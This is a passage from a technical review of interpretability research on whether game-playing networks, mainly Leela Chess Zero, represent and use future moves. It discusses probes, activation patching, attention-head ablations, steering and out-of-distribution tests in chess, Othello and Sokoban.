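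Rofin and colleagues also tested whether later tokens are predictable because of pre-cached features. For each of about 14,500 features in Gemma 2, an open language model, they measured how much switching it off changed later predictions compared with the next one. They then trained linear predictors of tokens up to five positions further ahead and checked which features these relied on. The features with the strongest delayed effects contributed less than those that mainly affected the next token, so a probe for future tokens in this model would mostly be reading breadcrumbs.

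Pre-caching would not count as lookahead anyway, because lookahead has to influence the present move. In the sine task, the stored value helps a later answer without affecting the present one.

### Choosing a floor for a claim of lookahead

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hidden states of a strong Othello network that always plays its first choice contain the move after its current one. The probe has to predict the square where the network will play on its following turn, before the opponent has replied. OthelloGPT would be a poor subject because it learned from random games, but Othello's rules make the reference points unusually easy to define.

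The ceiling on a probe's accuracy depends on how the opponent plays. If the opponent picks a legal reply at random, the researcher can try every reply and record the network's next move after each. If there are eight replies and the network plays on the same square after six of them, the best possible guess is right 75 per cent of the time. Averaging this figure over positions gives the exact ceiling, which could be well below 100 per cent even for a network that plans perfectly.

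The simplest baseline could use the move number and how often strong players take each square at that stage. A second could add the present board and its legal moves, much as studies of Sokoban agents use a baseline trained on the visible puzzle. A third could add the network's present move and the probabilities it gives to the alternatives. This would account for breadcrumbs, information used to choose the present move that also helps predict later ones. For example, a corner that is attractive now will often still be attractive next turn, so the network's second choice is a good guess at its following move even if the network does no lookahead.

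The floor must exclude the result of playing out a reply, just as Garg's Othello floor excludes the flips. A predictor that played out the replies would be doing the lookahead itself, and the floor would rise to the ceiling. Excluding these results doesn't fully separate the two, because a flexible predictor with enough examples could learn some of the consequences from the board alone. It therefore makes sense to follow Garg's advice to declare the features before seeing the probe's score and to report several floors.

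The choice of floor can change the conclusion. A probe might score 0.60 where the ceiling is 0.75. If the floor is 0.20, based on the move number and typical play, the probe recovers 73 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. Including the network's present move probabilities might raise the floor to 0.50, and the probe would then recover only 40 per cent. If that floor reached 0.60, lookahead would not be needed to explain the probe's score.

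The choice of test positions also matters, because some leave little or no gap between the floor and the ceiling. If the network will take the same corner whatever the opponent does, simple features already predict the move, so the floor is as high as the ceiling. If every reply leads to a different move and the opponent chooses at random, the move is hard to predict, which lowers the ceiling towards the floor. A position is informative when the following move can be predicted, but only by working out how the present move and the likely replies will change the board.

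## Leela Chess Zero: evidence that future moves are represented and used

Jenner and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one imagined above for Othello, but with chess, a very strong network, and interventions as well as a probe. They wanted to know whether Leela's hidden states contain the player's following move, and whether Leela uses that move to choose the present one. Most later work on lookahead in chess networks builds on this study.

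### One hidden state per square

The chess engine Leela combines a neural network with a search program that tries out moves and replies. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. A slightly smaller version of the network, also without search, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above those of most amateurs. Any lookahead in such play must happen inside the network, in one pass through its layers.

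The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a hidden state of 768 numbers for each square of the board. At the start, a square's hidden state records which piece stands there and which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move. The layers then pass information between squares. The network scores each possible move using only the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target).

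From this design, Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the last layers store the present move on its source and target squares, earlier layers might store future moves on theirs. They based their experiments on this guess.

The original Leela network receives several earlier positions as well as the current one, so changing a piece on the board would have meant inventing a history to match. The researchers therefore trained the network a little further to ignore the history, and it played as well as before.

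### Choosing the puzzles

Leela could play many positions well using rules of thumb, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where such rules are likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They count each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White's knight moves to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

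To filter the puzzles, they used a much weaker network called Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if

- the weaker network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent;
- Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50 per cent;
- the weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, passed. The first condition removes positions that a simple player can solve. The second ensures that researchers know which line to look for, since a failed puzzle could involve many different wrong lines. The third makes the reply nearly certain, so a probe could in principle predict the player's next move with close to 100 per cent accuracy.

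The exact filter conditions are somewhat uncertain. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* both reuse the original code and give the limits as 5 per cent for the player's first move and 70 per cent for the reply. If the filter covers only the first move, the third move may be obvious once the position arises, and so easier to guess from surface cues. If the filter also covers the third move, the weaker network cannot find that move even when given the board after the reply.

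The filter selects hard puzzles that Leela solves, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. In a discussion of the work, Jenner said the team had found these mechanisms much less often in random positions, though this evidence is only anecdotal. Sacrifices like the knight move to g6 also make up most of the filtered set, which is why the first two moves share a target square in 83 per cent of the puzzles.

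### Activation patching

To find out which squares hold information that Leela needs, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Run Leela on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, and run Leela on the altered board.
3. Run Leela on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the hidden state of one square with the hidden state of that square from the altered board.
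4. Let the remaining layers run normally, and measure how much less Leela favours the right move.

If the replacement makes a large difference, the original hidden state contained information that Leela needed and that the change to the board had altered.

The result depends heavily on the change in step 2. Putting an enemy pawn where it attacks the target square would make the right move worse for a reason any player would notice, and patching would then reveal only simple rules. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred changes for each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the right move below 10 per cent but hardly changed the weaker network's. They also dropped changes that made the position much better for the player, because these tend to replace the right move with an even better one.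 They then chose the remaining change that altered the weaker network's move probabilities least.

In the knight puzzle, the chosen change was on h6, between the rook's destination and the black king. A piece there would block the rook's check, so the sacrifice would no longer lead to mate. A player has to look ahead to the third move to see why the change matters.

Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds. If p is the probability of the right move, its log odds are log(p / (1 − p)). These are the results at layer 10, averaged over puzzles:

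| Hidden state replaced | Fall in log odds | Example of the same fall |
|---|---|---|
| Third move's target square | 1.88 | from 50% to 13% |
| Most important of the other 61 squares | 0.55 | from 50% to 37% |

The second row is a demanding comparison because it uses, for each puzzle, whichever of the 61 squares turned out to have the largest effect, while the first row always uses the same square of the principal variation. The 61 squares exclude the altered square and the first move's target, which matter for reasons unrelated to lookahead. The altered square dominates in the early layers because all the differences between the two runs start there. The first move's target dominates in the late layers because the network reads its final answer there.

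According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which repeated the analysis, the original method leaves out puzzles where the change to the board is on the third move's target square. In those puzzles, the change could trivially explain a difference in the square's hidden state. Leaving them out reduced the number of puzzles in the repetition from 20,670 to 12,080. In the remaining puzzles, the third move's target has the same contents on both boards, so any difference in its hidden state must come from computation that involves other squares.

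Patching shows that Leela's output depends on something stored on that square, but doesn't identify what it is. It could be a future move or a fact about the present board, such as whether a rook on h4 would have a clear path to the king. In the interview *38.3*, Jenner told Filan (2024) that the interventions need more interpretation than the probe before they count as evidence of lookahead. Jenner also said that the effects are often large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none, even after the filtering.

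The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. Alternatively, suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look any worse.

### A head that carries information back to the first move

If the third move influences the first, information has to travel from the third move's square to the first move's square. In a transformer, attention heads carry this information. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one square takes from the other. With 64 squares, each head has 4,096 weights, and Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, for a total of about 1.5 million weights.

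Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. To test whether this connection matters, they ablated it, setting only that weight to zero.

In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights of the same head to zero had a much smaller effect. The order of events in the patching experiment also fits lookahead, since the third move's target mattered most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target mattered most after layer 12.

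The intervention is very precise, but its large effect occurs in only a minority of puzzles and depends on sacrifices. In puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move, Jenner and colleagues still found a similar but weaker pattern when they patched whole squares. For L12H12 the pattern reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one. The head may be specialised for sacrifices, in which case Leela must use some other mechanism in the remaining 17 per cent of puzzles.

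### Heads that follow the movement of pieces

Looking ahead to a future move is useful only if the network can also work out what the move would achieve. Many of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues inspected the heads' weights and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. A rook head could help determine what a rook would attack from h4 before the rook has moved there.

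To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. In the knight puzzle, they blocked information from h4 in the rook heads. They left the connection from h4 to d4 intact, so the network could still represent the rook's move and would lose only its consequences. They used puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, since otherwise there might be few consequences left to work out.

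The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. If the square mattered only because of what it contains now, blocking it in the heads for other pieces should also have lowered the odds, but this had little effect. Blocking a random square in the matching heads also had little effect, so the drop did not occur simply because those heads are important to Leela's play.

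This comes closer than the patching experiment to showing that Leela uses the consequences of a future move. But these heads have other functions, and the effect could come partly from facts about the present, such as which squares a rook on h4 could defend. A network that looks ahead could use such facts, but so could one that has memorised a tactical pattern and checks whether its conditions hold.

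Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions, measuring the effect on Leela's estimate of its chance of winning instead of its choice of move, and the results were similar. This does not independently confirm the earlier results, because both outputs come from the same 15 layers.

### A probe for the third move

The interventions show that certain squares and connections matter. The probe tests whether the hidden states identify the third move. Its design copies the way L12H12 compares two squares. Let t be the first move's target and h(y) the hidden state of any square y. The probe estimates the probability that the third move lands on y as

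P(y | t) = softmax over y of [(U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c]

U and V are learned tables of weights that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The dot multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and c is a learned constant. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two hidden states separately. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

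Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15 per cent. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* used the original network with its full game history and obtained 90 per cent on its own set of 23,601 solved puzzles, selected by the same method.

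As with the grammar probes, beating an untrained copy does not show that the network plans. The untrained copy is an especially weak baseline here because a bilinear probe compares only two squares at a time, while predicting h4 in the knight puzzle requires combining the positions of the rook, the king and the pawn that will capture. Any trained chess network will combine such facts to some extent, whether or not it looks ahead, so ordinary chess knowledge could account for much of the gap between 15 and 92 per cent.

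Jenner and colleagues also give the probe the first move's target square, which they can read from Leela's output. This is a strong hint, because the first move is the hard part of these puzzles. Someone who already knows that a knight sacrifice on g6 is correct may find it fairly easy to guess that a rook will follow on the h-file. A fair baseline therefore has to include the same hint.

A classifier trained directly on the board would provide a baseline. It would receive the position of every piece and the first move, and learn from the same puzzles to predict the square where the third move ends. A small neural network would suit this, since it can combine facts about several squares without having learned to play chess.

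The weaker network's hidden states would provide another comparison. Little Demon 2 has learned how pieces move and which squares they attack, yet fails to find the winning moves. It is a convolutional network, which also keeps a list of numbers for each square, so the same bilinear probe could be used with little change. A score near 92 per cent would mean that ordinary chess knowledge is enough to predict the third move, while a much lower score would be good evidence that Leela's hidden states contain something more. However, the filter selects puzzles that Little Demon 2 gets wrong, which may put its hidden states at a disadvantage. A second weak network, not used for filtering, would be a fairer test.

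If the ceiling is 100 per cent, a floor of 15 per cent gives the probe a normalised score of (0.92 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or 0.91. A floor of 80 per cent would give 0.60. Nobody has measured stronger floors for Leela, so we don't know which score is closer to the truth.

Jenner similarly told Filan that the probing result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Jenner also described an attempt to connect the probe with behaviour by subtracting its direction from Leela's hidden states. This often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes of similar size. The team had no intervention that made Leela choose a different move by replacing one plan with another, so the causal evidence comes from removing information.

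### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz looked for longer plans by applying the same methods to the same network and testing for the player's third and fourth moves, the fifth and seventh in the principal variation. To test the seventh move, Cruz collected about 2,200 new puzzles and had to relax the filter, letting the weaker network give the first move a probability of up to 20 per cent and dropping the condition on the reply.

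Because sacrifices had behaved differently in the original study, Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each new square gets the next number. The knight puzzle is of type 112, since the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In type 123, all three squares differ. For puzzles with five moves, the effect of patching the fifth move's target depended strongly on the type:

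| Type | Moves three to five | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | the reply lands where the player just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | strong |
| 11234 | three different squares | moderate |
| 11233 | the player moves to the square of the reply | weak |

The effects for the third move follow the same order, strongest in type 112, weaker in 123 and weakest in 122. Cruz concludes that Leela processes near and distant moves with similar mechanisms, which respond to the pattern of squares rather than to how far ahead the move is. L12H12 fits this description fairly well. In types 11223 and 11234, it carries information directly from the fifth move's target to the first move's target.

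However, the rule has exceptions. In type 12334, L12H12 mostly carries information from the third move, although the rule predicts the fifth. For the seventh move, the order of the effects holds only partly. Cruz formulated the rule from the same results that support it, so the rule needs to be tested on new puzzles.

Evidence for the seventh move is generally weak. Patching its target square had a small effect in most types. In type 1123456, where all the later moves land on new squares, the seventh-move probe was only slightly more accurate than the same probe on an untrained network. Cruz describes Leela as considering moves up to the seventh, but the results support this much more strongly for the third and fifth moves.

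The probes also detected the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. In type 12345, the opponent's fourth move was harder to predict than the player's fifth, so accuracy does not depend only on how far ahead a move is. The untrained network also gave notably higher accuracy for the first and second moves than for later moves. Those two moves are therefore easier to guess from the position, and a single baseline is not enough for all moves.

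Different heads matter in different types of position. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by an average of 0.73 in type 112, the largest effect of any head on three-move puzzles. No head stood out in types 122 and 123. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, mattered more in long lines without a mate. The original results are averages over all these types, so they describe sacrifices and mating attacks better than Leela's play as a whole. Cruz acknowledges that the results do not settle whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

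### Two lines at once

All the evidence so far concerns one line of play. Jenner and colleagues reserve "search" for comparing several lines, and they don't claim to have shown that Leela does this. A network could examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if the line fails, without comparing that line to another.

To look for a second line, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and strongly favours one continuation after each. The two first moves and the two third moves also had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these conditions, and the four types that Cruz analysed contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

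With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the target of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers both lines.

Part of this result is arithmetic, since the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose Leela gives A 50 per cent, B 45 per cent and all other moves 5 per cent. If an intervention reduces B to 25 per cent and leaves the proportions among the other moves unchanged, A rises to 68 per cent even though nothing about A has changed. The fall in B is informative, because it shows that damaging a square from B's future lowers B's probability while A is also a serious candidate. This suggests that Leela represents the later moves of both lines in the same pass, but not that it compares the two futures.

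Work on BT4, a newer Leela network, also points to parallel processing. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into features that people can interpret, such as the squares a bishop controls, then switched features off to see which ones affected each candidate move. The features supporting different candidates formed largely parallel pathways. Information about a move gathered on its source and target squares in the later layers, which supports the guess about where Leela stores moves. But the candidates are alternatives for the present move, so the pathways provide only indirect evidence about future moves.

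Jenner described to Filan a small experiment that measured Leela's overall evaluation of the position, which avoids the problem that probabilities must sum to one. In a few hand-made puzzles with two ways to start a winning attack, interfering with one left the evaluation high, while interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. A network would behave this way if it evaluated a position highly when at least one of the attacks worked. The team never tested this systematically, partly because suitable positions are hard to find automatically. The Lichess puzzles are unsuitable because each has only one winning first move.

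## Leela Chess Zero: lookahead or learned patterns

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a LessWrong post, objects that Leela could produce all of these results by recognising tactical patterns that span several moves. In the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can deliver mate on h4, a network could have learned from many games that this sacrifice is often good when the black king is on h8, cannot escape to g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. At first the network would also play the sacrifice in some positions where it fails. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

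Such a network has to track whether the rook can reach h4 and whether anything can stop it there. So, as in a network that looks ahead, patching h4 or cutting the L12H12 connection would damage its play, and a probe could predict the rook's move.

The two networks differ in situations that training did not cover. If no training game contained a piece blocking this kind of mate, the pattern network might represent that the bishop can reach h6, but it would not connect that fact with the knight sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would work out the position after the rook's move and find that the bishop's block ends the attack.

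Jenner replied to p.b. that there is a continuous range between lookahead and learned patterns. A network could learn the sacrifice for one exact set of squares, then for the mirror image of the board, then for any piece that captures on g6. An example of a bishop blocking a rook's check on h4 might also teach it about blocks on h3, on other files, or against any mating piece. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle of this range, mainly because the same attention heads seem to serve many different positions.

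p.b. counts everything in Jenner's range as pattern recognition, because lookahead should work on combinations that were never in the network's training. The objection holds even without a sharp boundary between lookahead and pattern recognition, as long as some networks that clearly rely on patterns would produce the same experimental results. That seems right. Lichess puzzles come from ordinary games, so Leela's training probably included most of the tactics, even if it didn't include these exact positions.

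### A test based on Leela's forecast of the result

Besides its move probabilities, Leela outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss from a part of the network called the value head. If Leela plays the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, p.b. reasoned, it should also give a high probability of a win. If it only recognises the move as typical, that probability could stay low.

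For the test, p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. p.b. removed problems with invented rules and checked the solutions with the chess engine Stockfish, which left 54,424 problems, all with White to move and win. In many of them, White wins easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves.

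Leela chose the winning first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Its average forecast of a win was about 40 per cent for the mates it solved and about 30 per cent for those it missed. For a human or a search program, a longer mate is harder to find and leaves more room for error. Leela's forecast for solved mates stayed near 40 per cent whatever their length, and it solved the longer ones more often. Its higher success rate on longer mates is weaker evidence than it looks because, as p.b. points out, composers of short problems probably make the first move especially surprising, so a short mate can be harder to guess.

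Leela's forecast followed the balance of material. Among solved problems, it fell to almost zero when White was far behind in material, although White was winning in all of them. An outcome probe behaves this way when it relies on a surface cue. In ordinary games the side with more material usually wins, so a network can forecast results fairly well by counting pieces, but material is not a reliable guide to the result in composed problems.

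The gap between 40 and 30 per cent could have the same cause. If Leela is more likely to solve problems in which White has more material, its forecast will be higher for solved problems even without lookahead. Comparing solved and missed problems with equal material would help to settle this, just as comparing attempts at the same task does.

### Jenner's reply, and what the forecast measures

Jenner suspected that the problems were too hard. Leela might often play the right first move because it looks natural, without representing why it wins, in which case poor forecasts would be expected. The original study reduced this risk by dropping every puzzle whose first move a much weaker network could find. p.b. had considered such a filter but feared the opposite bias, because problems that one network fails may also be unusually hard for larger networks of the same kind.

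The forecast has another limitation, because it depends on more than the best move. Suppose Leela gives the winning move a probability of 45 per cent and every other move less. Suppose also that its chance of winning is 80 per cent after that move and 5 per cent after any other. Averaging over the moves it might play gives

0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.39

Leela would then solve the puzzle, because the winning move is its first choice, but forecast only a 39 per cent chance of winning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, reports that Leela's forecasts roughly match such averages. On one large set of puzzles that Leela failed, its forecasts of a win averaged 21.6 per cent, and the calculated figure was 23.0 per cent. A forecast of 40 per cent on a solved puzzle therefore shows uncertainty about the winning line, which is evidence that Leela doesn't calculate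 reliably, though it may still represent some future moves.

Jenner and p.b. agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Jenner thinks it plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b. accepts that the results fit a mixture, in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and lookahead occasionally helps. They disagree about whether the test rules out a substantial role for lookahead. The test covers only one unusual kind of position, so it can't rule out such a role in Leela's play in general.

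### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output does not. To read a move choice from a middle layer, they switched off everything that later layers add and passed the hidden states directly to the part of the network that scores moves. These early choices are meaningful, since in a tournament between versions of Leela that each played from a different layer, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 1082 at layer 10 and 2268 for the full network.

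They call a puzzle forgotten if the winning move is Leela's first choice at some layer but not in the output. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability of more than 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played, so that Leela could at least continue the winning line given its start.

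The earlier lookahead experiments gave similar results on these failures. Patching the third move's target square had a clear effect in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles where the test was possible. A probe predicted that square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

The right move could still have appeared in a middle layer by luck, since each puzzle has more than a dozen layers in which it could appear. In one example, Black wins by sacrificing a rook with a capture on g4. This move has a probability of 72 per cent at layer 4, 88 per cent at layer 10 and 12 per cent in the output, where a quieter rook move leads with 40 per cent. Layer 4 comes before the layers where the third move's square and L12H12 matter most. The high probability there may come from something simpler than lookahead, such as the general preference for captures that Sandmann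 and colleagues observed in early layers.

To find out how often lookahead supports the solution, the researchers cut the L12H12 connection in 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had shown an effect and the right move was still the first choice one layer before the output. The cut removed the right move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, while cutting the strongest other connection in the same head did so in only 5.8 per cent. Cutting the corresponding connection in a second head as well raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 per cent. These are lower limits because the information can also take other routes. The middle-layer solution therefore depends on information from the third move's square in a substantial share of forgotten puzzles.

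### A preference for safe play

In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the winning first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3 per cent of these puzzles, Leela's final choice is a quiet move instead. This suggests that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by steering Leela's hidden states. They used an old version of Stockfish, which scores positions on readable measures such as king safety and the threats each side faces, to calculate which change would make Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. When they added that change at layer 13, shortly before the output, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

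On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. It recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering therefore does more than recover solutions already present in the middle layers. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a network that plays more boldly will find some winning moves whether or not it has worked them out. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles fits the idea that later layers override correct solutions, though these puzzles were also closer to being solved before steering.

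The value head gives a further indication that Leela can recognise the winning line. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela chose. But to obtain this comparison, the researchers had to play each move on the board and run the network again. At the puzzle itself the picture is different:

| Puzzles | Forecast of a win at the puzzle | Forecast after the right move |
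|---|---|---|
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |

The gap of about 41 points at the puzzle is much wider than the 10 points that p.b. found for composed mates, as we would expect if the composed mates were too hard. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because the filter for solved puzzles selects positions in which Leela gives the right move a fairly high probability, and that alone raises the average forecast. The figures also don't compare puzzles with equal material.

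These experiments also do not rule out the original objection. A network that recognised a sacrificial pattern in its middle layers, and then rejected it as too risky, would produce the same probe results and respond in the same way to patching and steering. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6 per cent end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. If Leela does look ahead, its final choice does not reliably follow what it finds, even when mate is only two moves away.

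### Why success is a poor test

Representing a puzzle's solution and solving the puzzle do not always occur together. In a forgotten puzzle, the winning line can be present in Leela's hidden states and influence the move probabilities even though Leela plays something else. Leela can also solve a puzzle by luck, without having represented why the winning move works.

An outcome probe that predicted Leela's success perfectly would therefore put the forgotten puzzles with the failures and the lucky guesses with the successes, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of which puzzles involve lookahead. A low score would also be weak evidence against lookahead, because Leela's success can depend on whether a late preference for safety overrides the solution. The hidden states could contain the winning line in every puzzle and still differ only slightly between successes and failures.

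Leela's own forecast has the same weakness. In the rook sacrifice example, the winning capture reaches a probability of 88 per cent in the middle layers, but the forecast of a win from the puzzle position is only 4.5 per cent. It rises to 97.9 per cent after the capture is played. The forecast at the puzzle position matches Leela's final choice of move, which is wrong, and does not reflect the solution present in earlier layers.

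### Two other chess transformers

Lin and colleagues traced a similar failure in more detail in BT4, the newer Leela network. In their main example, White can mate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and ranks a pawn capture higher, at 35.8 per cent. Removing White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, raises the mating move to 91.7 per cent. Switching off a single feature that detects this pawn has almost the same effect. The researchers conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence in this position.

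They also traced part of the reasoning behind the mate. BT4 passes information about the bishop's control of h7 to that square, and separately represents which squares Black's rook defends. When they altered the hidden states so that h7 appeared defended, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent. The choice therefore depends on tactically relevant facts. But a pattern recogniser would check the same conditions, and finding a mate in one doesn't require considering any later moves. In another example, they traced a longer line and recovered the earlier lookahead result with more of the intermediate steps. These case studies cover particular positions and don't test whether the same computation works on an unfamiliar combination, so they add little evidence on whether BT4 looks ahead or relies on learned patterns.

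Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input. Litman varied the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the network's weights. At each setting, Litman switched off each of the 128 attention heads in turn, measured how much the score of a given move changed, and calculated the average depth of the effect:

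average depth = Σ(layer × effect) / Σ(effect)

For forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once, a higher rating moved the average deeper by 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer in the eight-layer network, depending on the piece. This shift may not mean that the network plans further ahead, as stronger human players do.

The other moves in the study are evidence against that reading. Quiet moves also shifted deeper, and so did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 of a layer. Litman then compared winning moves in puzzles with the network's best alternatives in the same positions. If deeper layers meant longer lookahead, the winning move's extra shift should grow with the length of the mate. It was 0.15 for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. For sacrifices, where lookahead should matter a lot, the extra shift was indistinguishable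 from zero.

Knight forks showed the largest shift, and a network could recognise a fork from the geometry of the pieces alone. One of the heads that gained most influence at higher ratings connects valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could attack them. This looks more like specialised pattern recognition than longer lookahead, but the experiment did not test whether the network represents future moves. We cannot infer how many moves a computation covers from its depth in the network alone.

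### Unfamiliar positions and new goals

A better test would put the network in positions where its stored patterns no longer help but the rules still determine what follows. Cruz suggests positions that are absent from the training data, or chess with slightly different rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, did this with a network they trained to copy Stockfish's moves. They first removed from the training data every position where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on same-coloured squares.

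On puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, such as those including a third queen, the network found the whole solution 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent on ordinary puzzles. This is impressive, but these puzzles can still contain familiar tactics, such as forks or mating patterns.

The network did much worse on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone king. It still made legal moves 90.2 per cent of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2.0 per cent of positions. The low match rate probably overstates the failure, since White may have many winning moves with so many pieces. Checking whether the chosen move still leads to a quick mate would be a fairer test.

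Whole games give a clearer comparison. Against five weak settings of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Against humans and programs on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches equally well in both games, while people also depend on familiar openings and patterns. If so, the network relies on familiarity more than a search program does. It could still do some lookahead, because lookahead also depends on judging which moves to consider and which positions are favourable, and those judgments may be worse in unfamiliar positions.

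They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last, although it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Captures still help Black win, so habits from normal chess remain useful.

Helpmates would change the goal more thoroughly. In a helpmate, both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, so the opponent no longer defends. p.b. proposed training Leela further on helpmates, arguing that a general lookahead algorithm should carry over to them, unlike a store of attacking patterns. Jenner expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network would, but mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition than to search. Leela already represents how pieces move and which squares they attack, which would help whether or not it looks ahead. Fast learning would therefore be hard to interpret unless the comparison included a network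 with the same basic knowledge and no sign of lookahead.

Another of p.b.'s proposals tests for lookahead more directly by controlling the training data. A network learns both to choose moves and to forecast forced mates, but the forecasting examples leave out one tactical pattern. A network that looks ahead could still predict mates that use this pattern by following the moves it has learned to play. Jenner objected that a narrow pattern might carry over from move choice to forecasting even without lookahead, because both outputs share most of the network.

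A stricter version would remove the pattern from all the training data and widen the gap in stages. The first network's data would include no positions where a bishop blocks a rook's mate on the h-file, the second's would include none where this happens on any file, and the third's would include none where any piece blocks a mate. All three networks would still learn how bishops move and what counts as checkmate. If accuracy on blocked mates fell sharply as the gap widened, the network would be relying on stored examples. If accuracy stayed high, and patching showed that the choice still depended on the square of the future block, that would be much stronger evidence of lookahead. The method is practical for networks trained on a fixed set of positions, and Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million of 528 million positions before training theirs.

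## Sokoban: editing an agent's plan to change its route

Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a small warehouse, avoids some of the problems that make Leela hard to interpret. A program can generate hundreds of thousands of new levels, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never encountered. An agent's plan is also a route on a grid, so researchers can specify a different plan exactly and then try to make the agent follow it.

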